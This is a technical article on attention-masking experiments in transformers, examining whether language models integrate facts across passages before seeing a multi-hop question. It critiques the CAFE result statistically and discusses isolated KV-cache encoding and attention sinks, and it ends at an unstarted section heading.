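# Attention masking as a test of whether language models combine passages before they see the question

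## How a language model reads several passages, and what an attention mask removes

Attention masking is a way to trace how information moves through a language model. The experimenter blocks chosen connections between parts of the input, leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and measures how much worse its answers get. Researchers have used the method to study where a model combines facts when it answers multi-hop questions, which require facts from two or more passages (separate texts placed in the prompt, such as search results).

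A language model might combine facts from different passages while it processes them, before it reaches the question. This is called early integration. Alternatively, in question-time joining, the model keeps the facts separate until it can use the question to determine which ones belong together. The difference matters to engineers because processing long passages takes a lot of computation. If the model doesn't use information from one passage when processing another, an operator could process each passage once, store the result and reuse it in any prompt. But if early integration helps the model answer, processing the passages separately would lose that benefit. Masking requires access to a model's internal computation, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

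### Tokens, layers and attention

In an invented example, the film passage reads "Ilse Maren directed *The Salt Orchard*", and the birth passage reads "Ilse Maren was born in Tromsø". The question is "Where was the director of *The Salt Orchard* born?" Both passages are gold passages, meaning that each contains a fact needed to answer the question. A realistic prompt would surround them with irrelevant ones. Maren is the bridge entity because she links the two facts, and the question describes her without naming her.

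A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Tromsø" may well come out as two or three tokens, in which case the model also has to write it piece by piece. The models at issue are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (48 of them in the largest GPT-2 model). Leaving out some normalisation steps, each layer $\ell$ makes two additions to the vector of token $i$:

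$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

The term $m$ comes from a small network that works on one token at a time. The term $a$ comes from attention, which draws on the vectors of other tokens. Attention is the only component that moves information between positions (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*), and every masking experiment depends on this. The vector at the token "Tromsø" can contain information about *The Salt Orchard* only if attention moves it there.

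Attention works by matching. Learned matrices turn each token's vector into three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The token then receives the average of the value vectors, weighted accordingly. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d$ as the length of a key vector, the formula is

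$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

Each layer runs several of these computations side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight.

The mask $M$ has one row for every token that receives information and one column for every token that might supply it. An entry of 0 leaves the score unchanged, while an entry of $-\infty$ removes the connection, because softmax exponentiates the scores and $e^{-\infty}$ is zero. In a model that writes from left to right, $M$ always contains the causal mask, which puts $-\infty$ wherever a token would attend to a later one, so that each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the resulting attention matrix as lower triangular, meaning that each token attends only to itself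 and earlier tokens.

### Prefilling includes the question

A model answers a prompt in two phases. In prefilling, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, including instructions, user input and any added context (*Foundations of Large Language Models*, 2025). In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time. The model stores the keys and values of every token it has processed in the KV cache, so it doesn't have to recompute them when each new token attends to earlier ones. The cache grows in proportion to the number of tokens, according to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management. *PrefillOnly* (2025), a paper on serving software, puts the size at around 12 GB for 100,000 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, a relatively small model.

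When the passages come before the question, the causal mask prevents the keys and values cached for the passages from depending on the question. Two users who ask different questions about the same passages, in the same order and after the same instructions, therefore need the same cached keys and values for those passages. *PrefillOnly* describes how serving software already uses this through prefix caching, in which one request reuses the cache of another that begins with the same text. Reuse has to stop at the first token that differs, because the keys and values of every later token may depend on it.

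Ordinary models keep the causal mask during prefilling, so their processing of the passages cannot depend on a question that comes later, even though the whole prompt is available at once. *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs* (2024) calls this constraint "unnecessarily restrictive" and fine-tunes models with it lifted inside blocks of the prompt, which shows that it is a design choice.

Prefilling covers the whole prompt, including the question, so a model can combine facts during prefilling without having combined them before the question. The two claims are easily confused. *CAFE* (Peng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on answering questions over many documents, defines implicit reasoning as integrating information across documents "during the prefilling phase, before the question is posed". The second condition is much stronger than the first. Prefilling ends by producing the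 first token of the answer, so if the answer is a single token, any combining must have happened during prefilling. Evidence that a model doesn't combine facts before the question doesn't rule out that it combines them at the question's own tokens.

### Three places where the facts can meet

Suppose the prompt gives the film passage, then the birth passage, then the question.

The model could combine the facts in the tokens of the later passage. In one layer, the vector for "Orchard" takes in the name Maren from its own sentence. In a higher layer, "Maren" in the birth passage attends to "Orchard" in the film passage, and its vector now represents a person who directed that film. In a layer above that, "Tromsø" attends to "Maren", and its vector now represents the town where the director of *The Salt Orchard* was born. All of this can happen without the question, and it takes several layers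 because each step needs the result of the one before. According to Peng and colleagues, the model can then take the answer from the final document without going back to earlier ones.

The model could instead combine the two facts at the tokens of the question, without needing any information to pass between the passages. "Orchard" in the question attends to the film passage and picks up the name Maren. A later token, perhaps the last one in the prompt, uses her name to find the birth passage and retrieve Tromsø.

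The model could also combine the two facts while generating its answer. Once it has written "The director is Ilse Maren, who was born in", the bridge entity is in the text, and the model only has to find her birthplace. This requires that the model can write the director's name before the town. If the prompt asks for only the town's name, the model has to predict the first piece of "Tromsø" from the last token of the prompt, so it must have combined the facts by then.

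Models may combine passages before they see the question because they learn by predicting the next token of long texts, in which earlier paragraphs often help predict later ones. Training therefore plausibly favors token vectors that carry information from earlier text. But before the question arrives, nothing marks which facts will matter. Ten passages make 45 pairs, each passage may hold several facts, and a token's vector has a fixed length. If a model prepared every combination, nearly all of that computation would go unused. This is a reason to doubt that models combine everything in advance, but a weaker one for two passages that share a name as rare as Ilse Maren.

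### Passage order fixes which fact can travel

If the birth passage comes first, "Tromsø" appears before any mention of the film, so its vector cannot contain information about the film. The birthplace can still reach the film's title, because "Maren" in the film passage attends to "Tromsø" and "Orchard" attends to "Maren". Information always moves from the earlier passage into the later one, so the order of the passages determines which fact moves and where the combined fact would be stored.

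Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, illustrate this with a prompt whose gold passages are fifth and tenth, while the chain of reasoning runs from the tenth to the fifth. The fifth passage can attend to the tenth in Flan-T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, but not in Qwen 2.5, which has one. They call an order that follows the chain of reasoning "forward" and its reverse "backward", and they expected the causal mask to do the least harm in the forward order. In the invented example, the forward order puts the film passage before the birth passage. The backward order still allows early integration, but there the film passage can draw on the birth passage rather than the other way round.

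A mask between two passages therefore has an effect only when it stops tokens in the later passage from attending to the earlier one. The causal mask already blocks attention in the other direction.

### What blocking does to the remaining weights

To block a connection, the experimenter writes an extra $-\infty$ into $M$. Suppose a token can attend to three others, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Exponentiating gives about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the experimenter blocks the token with the score of 2, the remaining two exponentials sum to 3.72, and their weights become about 0.73 and 0.27.

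The mask removes the blocked tokens' contribution and increases the weight of every remaining token. If the blocked tokens held a total weight of $b$, each remaining weight $w$ becomes $w/(1-b)$. When the blocked passage received 2 per cent of a token's attention, the other weights rise by about a fiftieth, which is negligible. When it received two thirds, the other weights triple and the token receives a mixture very unlike the one it would normally get, so a fall in accuracy may partly reflect that distortion.

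Other ways of blocking avoid the inflation. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, set the chosen attention weights themselves to zero. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, leave the weights alone and replace the blocked token's value vector with zeros, which they call Value Zeroing. In the worked example, both methods would keep the surviving weights at 0.24 and 0.09. These sum to only about a third, so the receiving token gets a smaller total contribution than attention ordinarily delivers. Geva and colleagues describe Value Zeroing as having effectively the same blocking effect as their own method. That is true of the blocked route, but the two methods affect the other routes differently. None of these methods removes one source while leaving the model in a normal state.

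### From stored facts to facts in the prompt

Geva and colleagues developed attention knockout to study how models recall facts from training. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J, a larger open model of the same general type, unfinished sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the correct next word is "Apple". They kept only sentences the model completed correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. Then they stopped the last token from attending to the subject's name in every head, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. They repeated this with the window centred on each layer in turn.

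Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the predicted token by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest drop at earlier layers. This suggests that the relation ("is owned by") reaches the last token before the subject does. Each block covered a window of layers because information can bypass a block on a single layer.

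Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, applied knockout to facts supplied in the prompt. They had GPT-4 write a short context for each of 1,209 factual queries, with the answer appearing exactly once, and gave the context and query to Llama-2 7B and Phi-2. Blocking the last token's attention to the answer word in the context lowered the probability of the answer by up to 20 per cent in Llama-2 and 25 per cent in Phi-2, while blocking its attention to the subject in the query lowered the probability by less than 5 per cent. The last token evidently took more information from the context than from the subject in the query. Because each answer needed only one fact, the experiment could not test whether the model uses one passage when reading another.

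Newer studies differ mainly in how precisely they specify the block. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which examines how models choose among options named in a prompt, blocks one kind of connection at a time, either in four consecutive layers or in all of them. It also blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers as controls, because any intervention might do some damage. *Back to the Question* (2026), on how irrelevant images mislead models, blocks connections only during prefilling and only within a chosen band of layers. *VLA-Trace* (2026), on models that control robots, tests blocks during prefilling and during generation in separate experiments.

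The same details matter for text passages. If the mask covers only the question's tokens, generated tokens can still attend directly to the passage. Formatting tokens between the question and the answer may also do so, unless the experimenter includes them in the mask. When the answer is one word, these formatting tokens matter more than the generated ones, because the model predicts the start of the answer from the last of them.

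### What early integration predicts

A passage-to-passage mask stops the tokens of a later passage from attending to an earlier one, and a question-to-passage mask stops the tokens of the question from attending to a chosen passage. The predictions below are for the prompt with the film passage first and a model that must answer immediately. They assume that the question-to-passage mask also blocks any tokens after the question from attending to the chosen passage.

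| Blocked connection | If the model relies on early integration | If the model relies on question-time joining |
|---|---|---|
| Birth passage to film passage | Accuracy falls | Little or no change |
| Question to film passage | Little change, since the birth passage already carries the film | Accuracy falls |
| Question to birth passage | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls |
| Question to both passages | Accuracy falls to about the closed-book score | Accuracy falls to about the closed-book score |

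The closed-book score is the model's accuracy when it is given no passages. It is usually above zero, because the answer may have appeared in the model's training data or the model may produce it by chance.

Only the top two rows separate the hypotheses, and one gives stronger evidence than the other. A model might be able to combine the facts either while reading the birth passage or at the question. Blocking the birth passage from attending to the film passage would then leave accuracy unchanged, even if the model normally combines the facts early. Blocking the question from attending to the film passage gives a clearer result. The birth passage can still attend to the film passage under that mask, so a large fall in accuracy means that the information it picked up was not enough to answer the question.

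Isolated encoding computes each passage's KV cache without attention to any other passage, which amounts to masking attention between every pair of passages. If models depend on combining passages before they read the question, isolated encoding should also reduce accuracy, and more so on multi-hop questions than on questions that a single passage can answer.

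## CAFE: masking attention between two gold passages

In May 2025, Peng and colleagues blocked attention between the two gold passages in a set of prompts, and accuracy fell by half a percentage point. They concluded that the model doesn't combine passages before it reaches the question. The experiment was a preliminary study for CAFE, their method for answering questions over many documents. CAFE uses the question's attention to select relevant passages, drops most of the others, and strengthens the question's attention to the most likely evidence. Masking helped them decide which connections to strengthen.

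### The scores

Peng and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on questions from the HotpotQA dataset. Crowd workers wrote each question to require two Wikipedia paragraphs, which are the gold passages. Each prompt placed these among irrelevant passages and was at most 8K tokens long. An answer counted as correct if the model's output contained the reference answer anywhere, a measure known as substring exact match.

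The test set contained 200 randomly chosen questions, so each question accounts for half a percentage point. In the table, "earlier" and "later" refer to the order of the gold passages in the prompt, regardless of which one holds the answer. The counts are derived from the percentages.

| Blocked connection | Score (per cent) | Correct answers out of 200 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5 | 121 | |
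| Later gold passage to earlier gold passage | 60.0 | 120 | −0.5 |
| Question to earlier gold passage | 48.0 | 96 | −12.5 |
| Question to later gold passage | 42.0 | 84 | −18.5 |
| Question to both gold passages | 29.5 | 59 | −31.0 |
| Question to one irrelevant passage | 60.0 | 120 | −0.5 |
| Question to two irrelevant passages | 59.5 | 119 | −1.0 |
| No passages in the prompt (closed book) | 23.0 | 46 | −37.5 |

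Blocking the later gold passage from attending to the earlier one reduced the number of correct answers by one, as did blocking the question from attending to one irrelevant passage. Blocking the question from attending to the gold passages reduced it far more. A cautious estimate puts the loss from blocking the question's attention to the earlier gold passage at between about 3 and 22 points, so this loss is unlikely to be due to chance in sampling.

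The masks on irrelevant passages are controls, which show that editing the mask doesn't by itself disrupt the model. They are a weaker check on the gold-passage masks, because attention from the question to irrelevant passages is presumably low and blocking it hardly inflates the remaining weights. When the gold passages are masked, such inflation may account for some of the 12.5- and 18.5-point effects.

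### From half a point to a claim about reasoning

Peng and colleagues wrote that the model "does not engage in implicit reasoning while encoding long inputs". Implicit reasoning is their term for early integration. In the version published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025, they added a footnote explaining that a model reasons implicitly when it encodes earlier documents into later ones, so that it can answer the question "using only the later one".

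Under this definition, information has to pass from one passage to the other, and the later passage must then contain enough to answer the question. The score of 60.0 concerns the first requirement, and shows only that the model can do without it as long as the question can attend to both passages.

The score of 48.0 helps show whether the later passage alone contains enough to answer the questions. If it did, blocking the question from attending to the earlier passage would do no harm, but at least 25 answers went from right to wrong. This is better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the half-point difference the paper relies on. It is still incomplete, because the model gave 96 correct answers under that mask, and some of them may have depended on information that attention had carried from the earlier passage into the later one.

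In the May version, Peng and colleagues also wrote that their finding agrees with an earlier paper, Yu and Ananiadou's *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?* (2024), but that paper doesn't test the claim. Yu and Ananiadou gave Llama-7B and GPT-J four example sentences, each labelled "foo" or "bar", and a fifth sentence to label. In each model, they identified the twelve attention heads that mattered most, six for each label. Setting the parameters of the six heads for the correct label to zero cut average accuracy from 87.6 to 24.4 per cent.

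Yu and Ananiadou propose that these heads compare the last token of the prompt with each label token and copy the label whose example matches best. This resembles question-time joining in that the matching happens at the end of the prompt, but none of their tasks needs facts from two passages, and they didn't block attention between the examples. In their account, each label token also gathers features of its own example, which can happen before the model reads the fifth sentence. They limit the hypothesis to classification and call for studies of other tasks. The published version of CAFE no longer cites them in its discussion of the masking result.

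### How large an effect 200 questions could hide

The difference between 121 and 120 correct answers is tiny, but the uncertainty around it is not. If the masked and unmasked runs are treated as separate samples of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.605\times 0.395}{200}+\frac{0.600\times 0.400}{200}}\approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from a gain of 9.1 points to a loss of 10.1. On this calculation, the mask could have a true cost of several points without showing it in this sample.

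The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because both runs used the same questions. What matters then is how many individual answers changed. Let $b$ be the number of answers that the mask turned from right to wrong, and $c$ the number it turned from wrong to right. The published totals tell us that $b-c=1$, but they don't reveal $b$ or $c$. For $n$ questions, the approximate interval for the loss is

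$$\frac{b-c}{n}\pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

and it widens quickly as more answers change:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | 95 per cent interval for the loss (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 6 | 5 | −2.7 to 3.7 |
| 11 | 10 | −4.0 to 5.0 |
| 21 | 20 | −5.8 to 6.8 |

A negative loss is a gain. The top row is only a rough guide, since the approximation is poor when so few answers change. The wider interval of about 10 points either way corresponds to roughly 96 changed answers, the number expected if the two runs were independent. Blocking one passage from another probably changes far fewer. But Peng and colleagues report only totals, so we can't tell which row is closest to the truth without their outputs for the individual questions.

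More questions would help too. With 2,000 of them, the unpaired interval would shrink to about 3 points either way.

### Two losses that add up exactly

In the table, stopping the question from attending to just one of the gold passages lowers the score by 12.5 or 18.5 points, depending on the passage. These drops add up to exactly the 31.0 points lost when both passages are masked. If every question needed both passages and had to attend to each of them directly, masking either one would lower the score as much as masking both, by about 31 points.

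It helps to count questions. Assume for simplicity that masks only turn right answers into wrong ones, and that an answer lost under a single mask is also lost under the joint mask. The 62 answers lost under the joint mask then fall into four groups:

- $n_E$ answers need only the earlier passage.
- $n_L$ answers need only the later passage.
- $n_B$ answers need both passages.
- $n_A$ answers need either passage, and it doesn't matter which.

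The three masks give three equations:

$$n_E+n_B=25,\qquad n_L+n_B=37,\qquad n_E+n_L+n_B+n_A=62$$

Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives $n_B=n_A$, so the number of answers that needed direct attention to both passages equals the number for which either passage was enough. Since $n_B$ can't exceed 25, at most about a fifth of the model's 121 correct answers behaved as expected if the model had to collect a fact from each passage when processing the question. The number could be zero, in which case 25 answers needed only the earlier passage and 37 needed only the later one.

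The exact match is partly luck, given the sampling error, and real masks sometimes correct wrong answers as well as making right ones wrong. Still, the losses are far from the pattern we would expect if every question strictly needed both passages.

The simplest explanation is that many questions need only one of their two gold passages. That passage comes earlier in some prompts and later in others, so the two single masks hurt performance on different questions, and the drops add up.

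Early integration could also explain part of the pattern. If the later passage's representations already contained the relevant fact from the earlier one, the question tokens would need to attend only to the later passage. Blocking the later passage lowered the score by 6 points more than blocking the earlier one, as early integration predicts. But the unpaired interval for that difference runs from −3.7 to 15.7 points, and models often make better use of text near the end of a prompt, which could also explain the difference. Blocking both the question and the later passage from attending to the earlier one would have helped separate these explanations, but Peng and colleagues didn't test this.

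### Questions that need only one passage

There is good independent evidence that HotpotQA contains many such questions. *HotpotQA* (2018) estimated that about 6 per cent of a sample from the development and test sets needed only one of the two paragraphs. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) estimated a far higher share after taking the irrelevant passages into account.

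They first built a model that could not combine passages. It read the question with one passage at a time, scored each passage separately, and took its answer from the highest-scoring one. In the standard setting, with two gold passages and eight irrelevant ones, it reached an F1 score of 67.08. F1 measures word overlap between the output and the reference answer. The best published system at the time scored 69.76.

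Min and colleagues then tested people on 200 bridge questions. Readers who saw all ten passages scored 87.37 F1. Those who saw only nine, without the supposedly necessary gold passage that leads to the answer, scored 82.06, about 5 points lower.

To find out why, Min and colleagues sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both passages. Another 35 could be answered from one passage because the irrelevant passages offered no plausible alternative. One of these asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. Only one actress in the ten passages held a government position, so a reader can ignore the film. Another 26 questions contained redundant clues, and 8 asked for only a single fact. The remaining 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

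Peng and colleagues' prompts were longer than the standard HotpotQA prompts, which should make some of these shortcuts harder to use. More distractors weaken the shortcuts but don't remove them. When Min and colleagues chose irrelevant passages to fool their single-passage model, its F1 dropped from 67.08 to 46.84, and training it on such passages raised the score to 60.10. With 500 retrieved passages plus the gold ones, the model still scored 53.12.

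Comparison questions, such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", made up 20 per cent of a sample of 100 training questions in *HotpotQA*. They often need both passages, but they have no bridge entity, so the later passage has no chain of facts to complete. A model can look up each person's birth date separately once it has the question.

Comparison questions can also produce losses that add up, even when both facts matter. Suppose the two birth dates come independently from the same distribution. A perfect guesser who knows both dates is always right. One who knows neither is right half the time. One who knows a single date can bet on whether it is early or late, and will be right three quarters of the time on average:

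$$\int_0^1 \max(u,1-u)\,du=\frac{3}{4}$$

Here $u$ is the position of the known date in the distribution, from earliest to latest. Hiding either date lowers the score by 25 points and hiding both lowers it by 50, exactly the sum of the two separate losses. Real models may not guess this well. Min and colleagues' single-passage model scored only 54.46 F1 on comparison questions that needed both facts, which they describe as close to chance.

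Knowledge from training has a similar effect. Llama answered 46 of the 200 questions correctly with no passages, and a mask reveals little on questions the model can answer from memory. Partial knowledge can also remove the need to combine passages. For example, if the model learned in training which actress played Corliss Archer, it can answer using only the passage about her career.

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (2020) calls the general problem disconnected reasoning, which occurs when a model doesn't use one supporting fact to select and use the other. The paper tests for it by removing each fact in turn and checking whether a trivial combination of the two outputs gives the right answer. Peng and colleagues' single masks come close to this test, although the other passages can still attend to the masked one. Under the simplifying assumptions above, at least 96 of the 121 correct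 answers stayed correct under at least one of the two masks. Most of the questions the model got right were therefore a poor test of whether it combines passages.

This weakens the evidence from the half-point result. If Min and colleagues' figure of 27 per cent carried over, about 33 of the 121 correct answers would have needed both passages. If the model had relied on early integration for all of them, the passage-to-passage mask would have lowered accuracy by about 16 points, which Peng and colleagues could hardly have missed. If it had relied on early integration for a quarter of them, the drop would have been about 4 points, which could easily go undetected with 200 questions. The experiment is good evidence against heavy reliance on early integration in this model, but it doesn't rule out a modest contribution.

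### What remains when the question can't reach either gold passage

With the question blocked from both gold passages, the model scored 6.5 points above its closed-book score, a difference of 13 questions. Peng and colleagues call the two scores similar. Sampling error alone could explain the gap, since the unpaired interval for the difference runs from −2.1 to 15.1 points.

If the gap is real, it could have several causes. The irrelevant passages may contain useful facts. In the standard version of HotpotQA, their wording is similar to the question's, so some may mention the right people or places. Having passages in the prompt may also change how the model answers, for instance by making it guess more often or write more. Substring matching favors longer outputs because they are more likely to include the reference answer. Taken literally, the measure would even accept "I don't know" when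 the correct answer is "no", because "know" contains "no".

Information from a gold passage could also reach the question indirectly, because later irrelevant passages can attend to the gold passage and the question can attend to them. If this happened, the model would be moving information between passages before it processed the question, contrary to the authors' conclusion. The small gap suggests that this route carries little information the model can use.

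Finally, the tokens after the question may have had access to the gold passages. Peng and colleagues don't state whether their mask covered the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt or the tokens the model generated, and this affects how to interpret the score of 29.5. If the mask covered them, the score only confirms that a model can't use passages it can't attend to. If it didn't, the model could attend to the question and both gold passages while writing its answer, yet it still lost 62 of its 121 correct answers. That would mean later tokens can't easily replace the processing done at the question's own tokens.

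The description of the experiment also leaves out which layers and heads the mask covered and how far apart the gold passages were. CAFE tested the masks on one model and one dataset, although the rest of the study includes two other models and MuSiQue, a harder multi-hop dataset. Prompt length may also matter. The same Llama model scored 76.5 when given only the gold passages and 60.5 when the prompt included irrelevant ones. A model that struggles to find the right passages in a crowded prompt may have less chance to connect them before it sees the question, so the passage-to-passage mask could have a different effect in a shorter prompt.

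### When attention between passages does harm

The half-point difference may mean that attention between the passages has little or no benefit, but it could also be the net result of a benefit and a harm. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *DSAS*, a NeurIPS paper, that weakening some of the attention between passages made models more accurate.

The method works in the last half of a model's layers and needs no training. It measures how strongly the question and the final token of the prompt attend to each passage, and turns this into a weight between 0.7 and 1. It boosts important passages in the middle of the prompt, because models tend to neglect text there. Passages with above-average weights count as key passages and the rest as irrelevant. It then multiplies the question's and final token's attention scores for each passage by that passage's weight, and the attention scores between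 key and irrelevant passages by the smaller of their two weights.

The full method raised the average F1 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across six sets of multi-document questions from 41.1 to 45.5. When Li and colleagues changed only the attention between passages, the average was 44.5, and the HotpotQA score rose from 43.6 to 46.6. When they changed only the attention from the question and final token, the average was 44.4, so much of the improvement from the two changes overlaps. In three other models, changing only the attention between passages added between 0.6 and 2.5 points on average. The paper gives no error bars, so the smallest of these gains may be due to chance.

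One plausible explanation is that gold passages normally pick up distracting content from irrelevant ones. But weakening some connections also strengthens the rest. In 1,000 HotpotQA prompts, Li and colleagues found that their method reduced attention between gold and irrelevant passages and increased it between the two gold passages, so the gain could come from either change. The multiplication can also strengthen some of the connections it is meant to weaken, because attention scores can be negative and multiplying a negative score by 0.7 moves it closer to zero.

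Their method also breaks the separation between passages and question that the CAFE experiment depends on. It uses the question's attention to decide which passages are key, then changes how the passages attend to one another. The passages' vectors therefore depend on the question, which the causal mask would normally prevent. The gains don't show that blocking attention between passages would help if the operator had to choose the block before knowing the question.

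Li and colleagues' results make it plausible that attention between passages helps with some questions and hurts with others. The drop from 121 to 120 correct answers that Peng and colleagues saw could therefore have come from their mask making one right answer wrong, or from it making eleven right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Li and colleagues' results don't show that two gold passages harm each other, because they mainly weakened connections between gold passages and irrelevant ones.

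## KV Packet: separating lost cross-passage attention from damage at passage boundaries

Peng and colleagues masked only the attention between two gold passages. Information from the earlier passage could still reach the later one indirectly, because an irrelevant passage between them could attend to the earlier one, and the later one could attend to that irrelevant passage. Isolated encoding blocks these indirect routes too, because no passage attends to any other, but it sharply reduces accuracy in models that weren't trained for it. In *KV Packet*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in the CAFE experiment, on 2,000 HotpotQA questions. Isolated encoding lowered its F1 from 0.460 to 0.215 (on a scale from 0 to 1).

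The performance loss from encoding passages in isolation is weaker evidence for early integration than it first appears, because isolated encoding also disturbs the model in ways that would hurt it on questions about a single passage. Chen and colleagues tried to measure the effect of this disturbance separately from that of losing cross-passage attention, and found that most of the loss came from the disturbance.

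### Masking every pair of passages

The mask $M$ is a square grid, and causal masking leaves only its lower triangle open. Dividing the rows and columns by passage splits that triangle into small triangles on the diagonal, where each passage attends to itself, and rectangles below them, where later passages attend to earlier ones. Isolated encoding puts $-\infty$ in every rectangle. The passages' open cells then form blocks along the diagonal, so researchers call the pattern block-diagonal. The question's rows stay open, so the question can attend to every passage.

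With ten passages there are 45 rectangles, and a mask on one pair of passages fills in one of them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, give the count of connections for $N$ tokens in $P$ equal pieces:

$$\text{full attention: } \frac{N(N+1)}{2},\qquad \text{isolated encoding: } \frac{N(N+P)}{2P}$$

For 8,000 tokens split evenly into ten passages, blocking attention between passages reduces the number of connections among passage tokens from about 32 million to 3.2 million, a cut of nine tenths.

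Running the model on each passage alone and joining the stored KV caches gives the same result as the mask. A token's vector enters the first layer with no information about other tokens. Under the mask, attention mixes it only with vectors from its own passage, which are the only vectors available when the model processes that passage alone. The first layer therefore produces the same outputs in both cases. Those outputs are the second layer's inputs, so the same reasoning applies to every later layer.

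Only the positions differ. A passage that the model processes alone starts at position 0, while in the full prompt it might start at position 3,000. Llama and Qwen models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. Writing $R_m$ for the rotation at position $m$, the score between a query at $m$ and a key at $n$ is

$$(R_m q)^{\top}(R_n k)=q^{\top}R_{n-m}\,k$$

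The score depends only on the distance between the two tokens, so moving a whole passage changes nothing inside it. The question does need the right distance to each passage, and one further rotation of the cached keys supplies it. The value vectors carry no position and need no change. After that correction, joined caches and a block-diagonal mask give the same answers, apart from rounding. (If the mask lets the passages attend to shared instructions at the top of the prompt, the separate runs must include those instructions as well.)

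### Why the question loses its way

The first token of a sequence can attend only to itself. In most language models it becomes an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of attention whatever its content. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how this happens in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks of the network add extreme values to a few coordinates of the token's vector. Normalisation then makes the vector nearly constant, so it can act almost as a fixed parameter for later attention heads. When the other tokens have little useful information for a head, its attention weight can go to the first token.

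An ordinary prompt has one such sink, at its beginning. If the model encodes ten passages separately, the joined cache has ten sinks, one at the first token of each passage. Chen and colleagues averaged the attention from the question over all layers and 50 prompts per dataset, and found sharp spikes at the start of every passage, a pattern that was absent from the model's training.

Zhang and colleagues had diagnosed a related symptom in December 2024. They measured the entropy of the question's attention,

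$$H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the weight on token $i$. Entropy is low when a few tokens take most of the weight and high when the weight is spread out. Isolated encoding raised it sharply. They traced this to the keys, which were shorter vectors than under full attention, above all at the start of each piece. Shorter keys give smaller scores, and softmax turns smaller scores into flatter weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, with an entropy of 0.83. Halve the scores and the weights become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, with an entropy of 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three tokens. *APE* (2025) describes the same flattening in a smaller test with 900 tokens in five pieces.

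When attention from the question is flattened, the model has trouble finding anything, even a single fact. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on prompts of about 8,000 tokens split into increasing numbers of separately encoded pieces. In the lookup tasks, the model has to find an item planted in the text. The question-answering column averages four datasets, including HotpotQA. Both scores are substring-match percentages.

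| Pieces | Looking up planted items | Answering questions from retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (full attention) | 99.5 | 60.3 |
| 4 | 81.6 | 50.8 |
| 8 | 41.0 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 2.2 | 41.8 |
| 64 | 0.0 | 33.0 |

Performance drops most on lookup, even though lookup requires the least combining of facts. Question answering probably holds up better because the model can answer some questions without the passages, whereas it can't produce a planted item without reading it. Zhang and colleagues gave every piece the same range of positions instead of numbering the pieces consecutively, but consecutive numbering produced similar trends.

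Across their settings, entropy and language modelling performance correlated at about 0.95. They note that this doesn't show entropy is the cause, so they tried to lower it directly. One method limited each attention head to the few pieces that the question attended to most. With 64 pieces and two selected, question answering rose from 33.0 to 48.5 per cent and lookup from 0 to 24.9. This repair acts only after the question arrives and restores no attention between passages, so the accuracy it recovers can't have depended on early integration. Some of the gain may not come from repair, though, since ignoring irrelevant passages can also help an undamaged model.

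The other method put a short shared prefix in front of every piece to serve as the sink. It also narrowed the gap, and even a prefix of line breaks worked in preliminary tests.

Acharya, Jia and Ginsburg (2024), in *Star Attention*, ran a similar experiment on a larger scale. They split prompts of 64,000 tokens into four blocks and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find planted facts. Accuracy was 99.5 per cent with full attention and 60.1 with isolated blocks. When they encoded each later block after a copy of the first block, then discarded the copy's keys and values, accuracy returned to 97.6. With random tokens in place of the copy, accuracy still reached 90.6, so about 30 of the 37.5 recovered points required no real text from elsewhere in the prompt. However, one token repeated for the whole length of a block gave a score of zero. Zhang and colleagues' line breaks may have worked because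 they formed a short prefix.

### Four conditions on HotpotQA

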